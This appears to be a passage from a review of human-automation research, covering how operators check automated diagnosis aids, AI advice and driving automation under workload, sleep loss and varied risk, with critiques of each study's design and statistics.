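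Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse in an earlier experiment with a similar life-support simulation. Their aid acted by itself unless the operator stopped it within a fixed time. People spent longer checking this aid than one that only made recommendations, and they coped better when it broke down completely. They gained nothing by hurrying, because the delay was the same whether they checked or not. With AFIRA, confirming a diagnosis quickly started the repair sooner. So how operators approve an aid's actions may matter as much as how much work the aid does.

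#### Can a simpler aid catch the failure of a more advanced one?

Designers might hope to keep the benefits of a highly automated system by adding a simpler aid that shows people where to look. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. The simpler aid highlighted aircraft on course to conflict or pass very close to each other, and left people to resolve the conflicts. The more advanced aid resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and others had both, and the automation failed once for each person.

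| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced only | Advanced aid | (baseline) |
| Both | Advanced aid | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Simple only | Simple aid | 42 points higher |

The highlighting helped people catch a failure of the advanced aid, and notice it 23.6 seconds sooner, as long as the highlighting was correct. When both aids failed together, people did worse than if they had never had the highlighting.

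The last row is a problem for a simple version of the lumberjack analogy, because people missed the failure of the less automated aid most often. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. In the terms used for alarms, they took the absence of a signal to mean that all was well. An aid that directs people's attention can do a lot of harm when it fails, even if they still make every decision themselves.

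These figures also suggest that if the highlighting fails in more than roughly 35% of the cases in which the advanced aid fails, people with both aids will miss more failures than people with the advanced aid alone. The rate could easily be higher than that if both aids use the same radar data or the same software. The estimate applies only to a first failure, since people may become more careful after seeing one.

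### Failing to look, and failing to see

People can follow wrong advice because they never look at the data that contradict it, or because they look and decide to believe the aid anyway. In the first Berlin experiment, 18 people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped at least one necessary check, and the other 11 had done every check. This might suggest that most of the 18 saw the contradiction and still believed the aid.

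The second experiment suggests otherwise. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings they had opened. The fifth could, but he could not clearly explain why he had gone along with the aid. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

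The researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. They may have paid no attention to the reading, as the researchers believe, but they may also have misread it because they expected it to be normal, or worked out afterwards what it must have been. Asking them after the decision cannot show which of these happened.

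In the first experiment, people who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. This fits the idea that the second group did not take in what they saw. It doesn't show that a longer look would have helped them, since those who caught the mistake may have slowed down because they had already noticed something was wrong.

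In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and most automation bias both occur because people withdraw attention from the automated task. How much attention they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the system. The second experiment fits this account well, since only one of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis knew that the readings contradicted it. The first experiment is less helpful, because nobody asked the 11 people who checked thoroughly what they had seen.

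The account is also hard to disprove. Skipping a reading and opening it without taking it in both count as lapses of attention, so the account can explain almost any error. A better test would measure attention before the aid fails and see whether it predicts who will miss the failure. The first experiment recorded one such measure, the time spent on each reading while the aid was still right. It did not differ between the people who later caught the mistake and those who missed it. So people may have missed the mistake more because of a lapse at that moment than because their attention had been fading for hours.

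A control room could require operators to open every necessary reading before they accept a diagnosis. That might have helped the 13 people across the two experiments who skipped a check, but not the 16 who had already opened them all.

### Better on average, worse when it fails

In the first Berlin experiment, the aid, AFIRA, improved performance overall but made people much more likely to err on the one fault it misdiagnosed. Across the 19 faults in the middle three blocks, including that one, people using AFIRA chose the right repair first about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for people without it. On the misdiagnosed fault, 57% of AFIRA's users were right, compared with 93% of those working alone.

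If people kept accepting 43% of wrong diagnoses, they would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. In practice, a few failures would probably make them check more carefully. The aid's benefit also depends on how hard the task is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on a difficult task but not on an easy one. A less reliable aid gave no clear benefit on either task.

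Checking a reliable aid less often can be reasonable. Suppose a full check takes 15 seconds and always reveals a wrong diagnosis, and accepting a wrong diagnosis adds ten minutes of work. Each check prevents an average of two minutes of extra work if the aid is right 80% of the time, but only six seconds if it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, the operator should stop checking if only time matters. But if a wrong diagnosis could kill the crew, checking would still be worthwhile at a much higher reliability.

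The operator also has to judge how reliable the aid is, which is hard to do from a short run of successes. An aid that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting 18 diagnoses in a row right, as AFIRA did.

Less checking does not cancel out the benefit of a more reliable aid unless its failures are unusually harmful. If an aid is right 80% of the time, it will make 200 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses, and operators who accept 10% of them will make 20 errors. If a better aid is right 99% of the time, it will make ten mistakes, and operators who accept half of them will make five errors. Each mistake is five times as likely to get past the operator, but there are one-twentieth as many. Even if operators accepted every wrong diagnosis from the better aid, they would make ten errors, half as many as with the first.

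In this example, the better aid does more harm overall only if its five errors are, on average, more than four times as harmful as the original 20. That could happen if engineers fixed the common, minor mistakes first and left the rare faults that operators had never practised handling.

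## How heavy cognitive load changes reliance

Operators may check an assistant less under heavy load even if they trust it no more than before, because checking delays other tasks. Opening a reading takes as long on a busy night as on a quiet one, but on a busy night it may leave a technician on hold or let a tank get closer to overflowing.

### The price of a check

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates this. Checking pays when:

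chance that the advice is wrong × cost of acting on wrong advice > cost of checking

Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator loses 100 points by acting on wrong advice. An operator who accepts every recommendation then loses an average of 10 points on each. On a quiet shift, the operator loses only 4 points by checking a recommendation, so checking is better. When other tasks need attention, the operator loses 15 points by making the same check, so it is better to accept the advice unchecked. The operator still believes that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so trust has not changed, but reliance has risen sharply.

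| Chance that the advice is wrong | Average cost of accepting it unchecked | Best choice when a check costs 4 | Best choice when a check costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| 10% | 10 | Check | Accept |
| 80% | 80 | Check | Check |

In this example, load changes the best choice only if the assistant is wrong between 4% and 15% of the time. An experiment that compares a very good assistant with a very bad one can miss that range. In Li's habitat experiment, one version of Bucky was never wrong and the other was wrong about 80% of the time. Even if Li had varied the workload, participants who knew which version they were using would have had little reason to change how much they checked.

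The model assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, each check saves an average of 5 points instead of 10, barely more than the 4 points it uses up on a quiet shift. Load may also make checks less effective, because a hurried operator can open a reading without taking it in. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) drops the assumption. In its model, a quick check catches the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing the calculation or asking an expert, catch more but take more effort. It also includes the work of redoing the task once an error is found, which the first model leaves out.

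*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people given AI advice weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort, and are likely to overrely on the AI when engaging isn't worth it. Those who do engage either verify the AI's answer or ignore it and do the task alone.

An operator's decision to check the assistant depends on how often they believe it is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who underestimates the error rate and stops checking, even though the true rate still makes checking worthwhile. This worker needs better information about the assistant, whereas one who judges it correctly but lacks time needs fewer tasks or a quicker way to check.

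### Monitoring alone and alongside other tasks

The best-known evidence that other tasks reduce checking comes from a simple flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people had to notice faults that an automated monitor missed. They became poor at noticing these faults when they also had to steer and manage fuel, if the automation's reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

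*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what seems to be the same multi-task experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while the automation monitored four gauges. For some people, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for others it caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine.

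People with the alternating automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among people whose automation was constant and improved only partly when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

Glancing at the gauges makes steering somewhat less accurate when a target is drifting across the screen, but has almost no drawback when there is nothing else to do. This can explain why people did so much better without other tasks. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they were still to supervise the automation. A missed fault did little harm, because the simulator corrected it after ten seconds. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore have been a sensible reading of the instructions.

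The model explains the other results less well. Looking should be more useful when the automation misses seven faults in a block than when it misses two, but the two groups with constant automation did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It is harder to explain why people did best with the alternating automation, since its average of 4.5 missed faults per block fell between the two constant levels. The researchers suggest that people who see automation behave the same way every time form an early opinion of it and stop reconsidering. The simple model can't account for this because it doesn't include how people form their beliefs about the error rate.

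It is also unclear how much of the effect was mental. The gauges, the target and the tanks were in separate windows, so people who were steering had to look away to see a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Extra work that left the eyes free, such as listening to the radio, might do less damage.

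### What busy aviators hand over

More recently, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a later version of the same simulation. The aviators had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. In each of four five-minute trials, they responded to warning lights, retuned radios, kept a target centred and kept two fuel tanks at the right level. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a flashing light suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

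The researchers set the automation's reliability to 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two. They also varied the order of easy and hard stretches within a trial. Neither change significantly affected how much the aviators used the automation.

This is weak evidence that load doesn't matter, because every trial contained both easy and hard stretches. The simulator's difficulty setting ran 3, 9, 6, 9, 3 in one order and 9, 3, 9, 6, 9 in the other. If the stretches were equally long, the average difficulty was 6 in the first order and 7.2 in the second. A better test would compare how much people used the automation in easy and hard stretches, but Ranes and colleagues do not report this.

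The reliability settings were also unusual, because they changed how quickly and precisely the automation worked rather than how often it was right. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, explain that automation set to 70% still responds correctly to every light and radio call, but later than at higher settings. If an operator has ten seconds to respond to a light, the automation responds after one second at the 90% setting and after three at the 70% setting. At the lower setting, it also keeps the target less well centred. The aviators therefore had no wrong advice to catch, and the experiment tested whether they would hand over work, not whether they would check it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both settings were good enough for people with four tasks to do, which seems likely.

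The aviators' workload ratings were related to one kind of use, switching the automation on when prompted. The ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed a prompt and 15.85 when they did not. The units are unclear, because Vogl and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 10 and both averages exceed it. The researchers think people under load accept help more readily. But the prompts appeared when performance was dropping, so a difficult moment could have both raised the aviators' workload and given them a good reason to accept.

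Without a prompt, whether aviators handed over a task depended mainly on which task it was. They handed over fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and steering in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. Handing over fuel management or steering frees more time because both need constant attention, while the radio and warning lights need only an occasional response.

The aviators' performance scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time they used automation, but their workload ratings barely changed. They may have kept watching the tasks they had handed over.

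Self-reported trust did not predict how long the aviators used the automation, or whether they switched it on unprompted or after a prompt. They filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and the 12-item questionnaire by Jian and colleagues after each trial. People who scored higher on the first also tended to score higher on the second, but neither score predicted use. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so this study could easily have missed the weak link between trust and reliance that larger studies have usually found.

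### After a night without sleep

Workload can also rise when the tasks stay the same but the person has less capacity. The Berlin team behind the AFIRA experiments tested this with 32 engineering students in AutoCAMS. Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half used the diagnosis-only version of AFIRA, and half used the most automated version.

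These students checked the aid's diagnoses more when they were tired. At night they made 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which half the students did during the day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who saw it during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night (exact test, p = 0.04).

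Everyone who saw the wrong diagnosis at night had done the day session first, and everyone who saw it by day had done the night session first. Session order may therefore explain part of the gap in errors. It less easily explains the difference in checking, which compares the same people by day and by night.

The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day had already been checking less than the nine who caught it. They made about 76% of the necessary checks on the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, compared with 95% for the other nine. On the critical fault they made 62%, while the nine made all of them. Skipped checks therefore seem to have mattered more here than in the first Berlin experiment, where most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading.

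While taking this extra care at night, students responded more slowly to the icon they had to click and rated their workload and effort higher. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when the researchers took it away for the last block.

The Berlin team suggest that the students knew they were impaired and tried to compensate, or that they kept busy to stay awake. Either explanation would fit the cost model only if the model included more than the effort of checking. A tired operator finds checking harder, but may also expect a wrong repair to be harder to correct. The researchers add that people may respond this way only when they have little else to do, in which case the result would not apply to an exhausted operator in a real emergency.

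Priorities may help explain why strain reduced checking in the flight simulation but not in AutoCAMS. In the flight simulation, the researchers told people to focus on steering and fuel, and their supervision of the automation suffered. In AutoCAMS, diagnosing faults was the main job, and people let the clicking slow down instead. None of these experiments varied the priorities, but a new one could easily do so by giving everyone the same tasks and telling half of them that checking the aid comes first.

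### Task load and felt workload

These experiments varied load in different ways. Task load is what the experimenter sets, such as the number and difficulty of tasks. Two people with the same task load can feel very different workloads. A study of people working with a robot found that task load and felt workload were related to trust in opposite directions.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 54 people build a pyramid of ten blocks. They placed some blocks by steering a robot arm with a keyboard, and the robot placed the others by itself. They could take over before any of the robot's steps, but then lost the reward for that block. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost everything they had earned in that session.

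Participants did the task three times, in random order. In the easiest session they could see the blocks directly, in the second they had only camera images, and in the hardest those images were inverted. Participants rated their overall trust in the robot higher after the hardest session than after the easiest, with averages of 5.45 and 4.55 out of 7. Sato and colleagues also found higher trust under heavy multitasking, in a task that involved risk.

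Within the hardest session, however, people whose felt workload had risen more tended to trust the robot less. The two results are compatible. Inverting the images made steering much harder for everyone but left the robot's performance unchanged, and participants took about seven times as long per block as the robot did. This made the robot the better partner by comparison, which could have raised trust across the whole group. People who were struggling may still have become frustrated with everything, including the robot. Trust may also have reduced felt workload, since people who trusted the robot could worry less about its steps.

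The higher trust in the hardest session may therefore have come from participants losing confidence in their own steering rather than from mental load itself. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the view unchanged and having people do mental arithmetic while they steered.

The study also provides little evidence about reliance. Guo and colleagues suggest that people took over from the robot less often under high load, but they report no counts. Their behavioural measure of trust, adapted from an economics game about dividing money, suggested higher trust after the hardest session, but the actual division of blocks stayed the same throughout.

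Some of the reported numbers also don't fit a sample of 54 people. The averages for the individual questions are all multiples of one eleventh, a pattern that ratings from 54 people cannot produce. The researchers report a p-value of 0.026 for the difference in mental demand between the easiest and hardest sessions. This matches what their averages and standard deviations give for 11 people, whereas with 54 people the p-value would be far below 0.001. At least some of the results seem to come from a much smaller group than the study describes, so they are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

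### When the aid adds to the load

Operators may also ignore the aid, because advice takes effort to read, understand and reconcile with what they already think. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) calls this effort cognitive burden, and cites research in which people took less advice from algorithms when it was harder to process. It argues that for people who consider themselves experts, part of the burden is repeatedly judging whether to trust the AI.

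The earlier example can include the effort of reading the assistant's explanation. Suppose that a practised operator loses 20 points by diagnosing a fault alone, whether or not the shift is busy, and 10 points to occasional errors by following the assistant unchecked. If reading the explanation adds 5 points on a quiet shift, the total loss is 15, and following the assistant is better. If reading adds 15 points on a busy shift, the total is 25, and the operator will do better alone. A one-line recommendation that added only 2 points would still be worth following. For a novice, whose own diagnosis gets much slower under pressure, following the assistant might be worthwhile even with the long explanation.

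Ranes and colleagues note that in some studies people used automation more when a task became demanding, while in others they switched it off, perhaps because they felt more exposed or less in control. Guo and colleagues describe a similar split in research on robots. People supervising a robot may trust it less under load, when they have too much information to follow, while people assisted by a robot tend to rely on it more, sometimes while doubting its advice. They also cite a study of self-driving cars in which most people were willing to give up control in simple conditions but wanted to keep it in complex ones.

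Results also conflict when the task itself gets harder. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task becomes more complex, and that studies of reliance often leave out task difficulty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), by contrast, describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as assignments called for more advanced thinking. Both could be true. A harder task makes the AI's work harder to check, which may affect novices more, but it may also make people suspect that the AI is wrong, especially if they know the subject.

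Parasuraman and Riley warned in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that trust, workload and risk interact, and that large differences between people make it hard to predict who will use automation. Experimenters can simplify the problem by changing one thing at a time. Making the main task harder changes the time and effort needed to check the aid or work without it, and also the chance that the aid is wrong. Adding an unrelated second task leaves the aid just as accurate, so it is easier to trace any change in checking to the tasks competing for the operator's time and attention.

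## What changes when mistakes have consequences

A student who accepted AFIRA's wrong diagnosis had to control the oxygen by hand for a few more minutes, but the same mistake in a real spacecraft could suffocate the crew. Researchers can keep volunteers about as busy as operators, but they can't ethically put them in comparable danger, so most people in the experiments described so far had little to lose by accepting bad advice.

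*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review of trust theories and experiments, argues that people need trust only when they face a risk or think they do. Experiments in which volunteers have nothing at stake may therefore fail to measure trust. A volunteer in such an experiment may accept every recommendation from an aid they distrust because checking is tedious.

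Situational risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity for the person doing the task. A 10% chance of losing one hour and a 1% chance of losing ten hours are equal risks by this definition, because the average loss is six minutes in both cases. Experimenters can raise the risk by increasing either factor.

The model for checking predicts that more severe mistakes can make a check worthwhile. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong repair loses 100 points, accepting its advice unchecked loses 2 points on average, so a 4-point check is not worthwhile. If a wrong repair loses 500 points, the average loss rises to 10 points, and the operator should check. The operator's opinion of the assistant is the same in both cases, so higher stakes could increase checking without lowering trust.

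### Ways to put volunteers at risk

The cheapest way to add stakes to an experiment is a cover story. Participants in a route-planning experiment by Perkins and colleagues read about hazards on the road, and Li's volunteers had to save an imaginary crew from poisoning. A story can describe any catastrophe, but participants face no consequences themselves if it happens.

Other researchers put pay at stake. The loss is real but small, from ten cents a question to a few pounds a session. A third method is to warn people that they will have to stay longer, without extra pay, if they do badly. Sato and colleagues used a version of this in 2020, telling half of their participants that they might have to repeat the experiment. Those participants rated the risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the others, though the researchers never carried out the threat. This method works only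 if people believe the warning, and even then they are facing an hour's boredom, which is much less serious than an injury.

Virtual reality can simulate physical danger without causing harm. People standing at a virtual height have some of the same physical and psychological reactions as people at a real one, even though they know they are in a laboratory and can take off the headset.

### Checking an aid at 70 metres

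Hoesterey and Onnasch used virtual heights in an experiment published in 2022. Participants played an operator repairing transmitter masts on another planet. A capsule carried them to each fault, and they had to walk out along a ramp to fix it, physically crossing the laboratory. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some trials and 70 metres up in others.

Six kinds of atmosphere could damage the ramp, and each required a different protective coating. Participants could identify the atmosphere from four readings on a control panel. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack. Anyone who didn't get back to the capsule in time fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. Throughout the task, participants listened to a voice reading out numbers and pressed a trigger when they heard their own number.

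Each participant had one of two automated aids. The simpler one reported whether the atmosphere was harmful and, if so, narrowed the six possibilities to three. The more advanced one named the atmosphere and listed the liquids to mix for the coating. If the atmosphere was harmful, participants needed two readings to finish the simpler aid's diagnosis or to verify the advanced aid's. They needed all four readings to confirm that it was harmless. Both aids were always right, but the researchers told participants only that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify it for their own safety.

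The analysis covered 65 people, 31 with the simpler aid and 34 with the advanced one. Each completed eight blocks of four trials, alternating between the two heights.

The height made the task feel riskier. It accounted for about half of the variation in risk ratings not explained by the other effects in the analysis (partial eta squared, ηp² = 0.51). People also made more of the necessary checks at 70 metres, although this effect was much smaller (ηp² = 0.10). Nearly all of the increase came from people with the advanced aid. Those with the simpler aid checked about as much at both heights because they couldn't finish the diagnosis without opening readings.

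At 70 metres, the advanced aid's users still checked less than the other group, but the gap was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 near the ground. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (ηp² = 0.06). The gap in decision times was also smaller at 70 metres, at 0.78 standard deviations compared with 1.01, but that difference just missed significance (p = 0.051).

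Rated trust did not differ between the heights, either on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues or on a single question about how much people trusted the aid. The cost model predicts this, because a higher ramp makes a wrong diagnosis worse without making it more likely. People with the advanced aid gave lower questionnaire scores than the other group early on, perhaps because they saw their job as catching the aid's mistakes, but by the end both groups gave similarly high ratings on the single question.

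#### How much the fall can show

Neither aid made a mistake, so the experiment shows that people checked more when they felt at risk, but not whether they would have caught an error. In the AFIRA experiments, some people opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also excluded three people who never checked the aid in any trial, despite the danger. They were excluded as statistical outliers, but they are exactly the people a safety manager would worry about. The analysis also left out one person with a severe fear of heights and another who stopped after first seeing the drop, so the results describe only people with neither extreme reaction.

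Participants' risk ratings fell between the first and last blocks, especially for the 70-metre trials. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect the extra checking to fade too as operators get used to a danger. This is plausible, but it had not happened by the end of their session. People with the advanced aid checked less and less near the ground, but their checking at 70 metres showed no clear drop.

The alternating heights may have helped keep participants careful, because the change every four trials reminded them that a mistake now mattered more or less than before. A plant operator faces roughly the same danger every night, often for years without an accident, and gets no such reminder.

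People can also check carefully when they aren't in danger. Across the whole virtual-reality experiment, people made about 68% of the necessary checks on average. The students using AFIRA, who faced no threat of a fall, made more than 90%. The tasks and the number of readings differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training and task design can matter as much as fear.

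### Does risk make trust matter more?

Risk could also change how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. Chancey and colleagues tested this in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, where 88 people flew a simulated aircraft with an imperfect alarm system. Half of them believed that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay.

*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, sets out two conditions for trust to guide behaviour. The person must face an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system, and must recognise a risk in that choice. An alarm presents an obvious choice because the person has to respond to it or ignore it, but when the system is silent there is no obvious choice, so people may carry on with their work without considering whether they trust it to detect faults.

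The researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. They tested whether people trust an alarm less when it gives more false alarms, and whether, at the same false-alarm rate, people who trust the alarm less also respond to it less. If both are true, trust may explain part of the effect of false alarms on behaviour.

Across all participants, trust helped to explain why people responded less to a system with many false alarms, but not why they stopped relying on the silence of a system that missed many faults. The researchers then examined three components of trust separately: beliefs about how well the system performs, how it works and what it is for. In the higher-risk group only, beliefs about the system's purpose helped to explain how false alarms affected responses to alarms, and beliefs about how it works helped to explain how false alarms affected reliance on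 silence.

This modestly supports the idea that risk strengthens the link between trust and behaviour. Each level of risk had only 44 people, and only 22 of them would have used a system prone to false alarms if the researchers divided them evenly. The researchers set how reliable the alarms were, but not how much people trusted them. Someone cautious by nature might both rate the system lower and ignore more alarms, which would look like an effect of trust.

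Two earlier experiments, Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), fit the same account. In both, the alarm system's errors changed how people responded, but trust did not explain the change. Neither experiment varied risk. However, participants in the second were paid according to their performance, so they had something to lose. A lack of risk therefore can't be the only reason trust did not explain the change.

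Hoesterey and Onnasch's results are consistent with Chancey's argument but do not test it, although they regard them as further support. They found that average trust stayed the same when risk rose, while the argument concerns whether the people who trust an aid more are also the ones who check it less. Comparing the link between trust and checking at the two heights would test the argument, but they did not report this comparison.

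#### Risk and a second task

Sato and colleagues combined risk with the load of a second task. Their 40 participants steered a drifting target while a warning system that was right 70% of the time monitored four gauges. Each person did the steering task at an easier and a harder level, and the analysis included 38 of the participants.

When steering was hard, people who had heard the warning about repeating the experiment trusted the system's performance more than those who had not (scores of 48.5 and 42.8). When steering was easy, the scores were about the same (45.2 and 46.3). The data were 4.6 times as likely under a model in which the effect of load depended on risk as under one in which it did not, which is moderate evidence that it did. Within each risk group, the evidence that load changed trust was inconclusive.

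Perhaps busy people felt they needed the system more when mistakes had consequences, although the harder steering did not make them feel busier (their NASA-TLX scores were 51.7 and 49.8 out of 126). The result is therefore about a harder steering task rather than a heavier felt workload. There was no clear evidence that risk changed where people looked, how fast they responded or how many errors they made, so higher trust may not have changed how much they relied on the system.

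### Why experiments disagree about risk

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that risk lowered trust as well as reliance. Forty people in a driving simulator could watch videos on a tablet while an automated system drove. Their first drive was in sunshine. Their second was in heavy rain, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told them that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

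Average trust fell from 5.72 out of 7 on the first drive to 3.77 on the second. Drivers took over from the automation an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%.

The rain and the lost pay made mistakes more likely or more costly, but the swerves were also evidence of how well the automation drove. On a third drive, without the rain or the risk of losing pay, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time, and trust dropped by around a third after the first failure. Those swerves were much stronger, but they show that bad driving alone can lower trust considerably. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* separates situational risk from relational risk, which is the risk people see in depending on a particular agent. Relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust.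 Ebinger and colleagues raised both kinds of risk together, while Hoesterey and Onnasch raised the height but kept their aids perfect. That difference probably explains why trust fell in Ebinger's experiment and stayed level in Hoesterey and Onnasch's.

Higher stakes can also make people rely more on an AI. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in images of cartoon creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50, and keeping it required higher accuracy.

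The higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). Their overall accuracy was no better, and their trust ratings were no different. They had no financial reason to over-rely on the AI, because someone who followed it every time would have been right on 70% of the images, and this group expected to lose the whole bonus below 75%. The same person would have kept £1 under the other group's rules.

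Johnson concludes that when more was at stake, people who deliberated longer deferred more to wrong advice. The published estimates support a weaker conclusion, that longer deliberation stopped helping but did not make people worse. In the lower-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it. In the higher-stakes group, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (an odds ratio of about 0.99). It is also unclear how much higher the stakes felt to the second group, since both groups gave the task the highest median rating for importance.

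In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. The amount of money at risk varied between decisions, and participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk decisions, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and rated their workload higher.

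The calculator may explain the difference, because a worried participant could pay for useful evidence, whereas one in the diagnosis experiment could only look again at a confusing image. Higher stakes seem to make people try harder, but what that effort achieves depends on what they can do besides accept the advice.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six hard questions about films. Participants could ask an AI that was nearly always wrong or say that they didn't know. In one experiment with 843 people, some earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Among those with access to the AI, the money reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. It also raised the share of "I don't know" responses from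 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who had the same money at stake but no AI. Under the scoring rules, those with the AI would have done better on average by declining every question.

| Experiment | What raised the risk | Alternative to accepting the advice | Reliance under higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | A longer virtual fall | Open readings that settle the diagnosis | Lower |
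| Loft and colleagues | More money on a decision | Pay to use a calculator | Lower |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Rain, swerves and lost pay | Watch the road or take over | Lower |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Ten cents per answer | Answer from memory or decline | Slightly lower |
| Johnson | A larger bonus and a deadlier disease | Look at the image again | Higher for wrong advice |

This explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. A more direct experiment would repeat the diagnosis task at low and high stakes and give half the participants access to a laboratory test that reveals the true answer. If the explanation is right, higher stakes should reduce overreliance only for participants who have the test.

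Sometimes the alternative to automation is another adviser. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes had 40 people choose routes for a military convoy using an automated map and advice from a human. When the danger of attack was higher, people relied more on the map and less on the human. They had good grounds to do so, because in the high-risk condition the human gave no reasons and always contradicted the record of past attacks. The result therefore need not reflect the general preference for automation under risk that some researchers have inferred from it.

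Other comparisons of human and automated advice have had the opposite result. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 people a similar convoy task in *In Automation We Trust?* (2016) and found that trust in the human adviser rose with perceived risk. Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) found that trust in an AI fell relative to trust in a human when the risk was high. None of this shows whether people advised only by an AI would check its advice more when the risk is higher.

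### From safe simulations to dangerous work

Researchers rarely measure risk and behaviour together. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, searched for studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations and selected six. Only one, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, varied the level of risk and recorded a change in behaviour. Another, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and found that they kept overrelying on the AI. The other four did not measure how reliance changed. Of the six studies, most of those that were experiments created risk only through how the researchers described the task.

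The selection is small, comes from one database, and does not include Hoesterey and Onnasch. The search terms centred on AI, so the search could easily have missed experiments that call the same kind of aid "automation". Fike and colleagues conclude that reliance often does not fall as far as trust does, but with so few behavioural studies, that conclusion rests mainly on Klingbeil's experiment.

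A low-stakes simulation is most useful for comparing designs. In virtual reality, the advanced aid led to less checking than the simpler one at both heights, so a test near the ground would have ranked them correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. The ratio of 0.94 to 0.69 cannot be used to correct other results, because it depends on that task, those aids and a fall that people knew was virtual.

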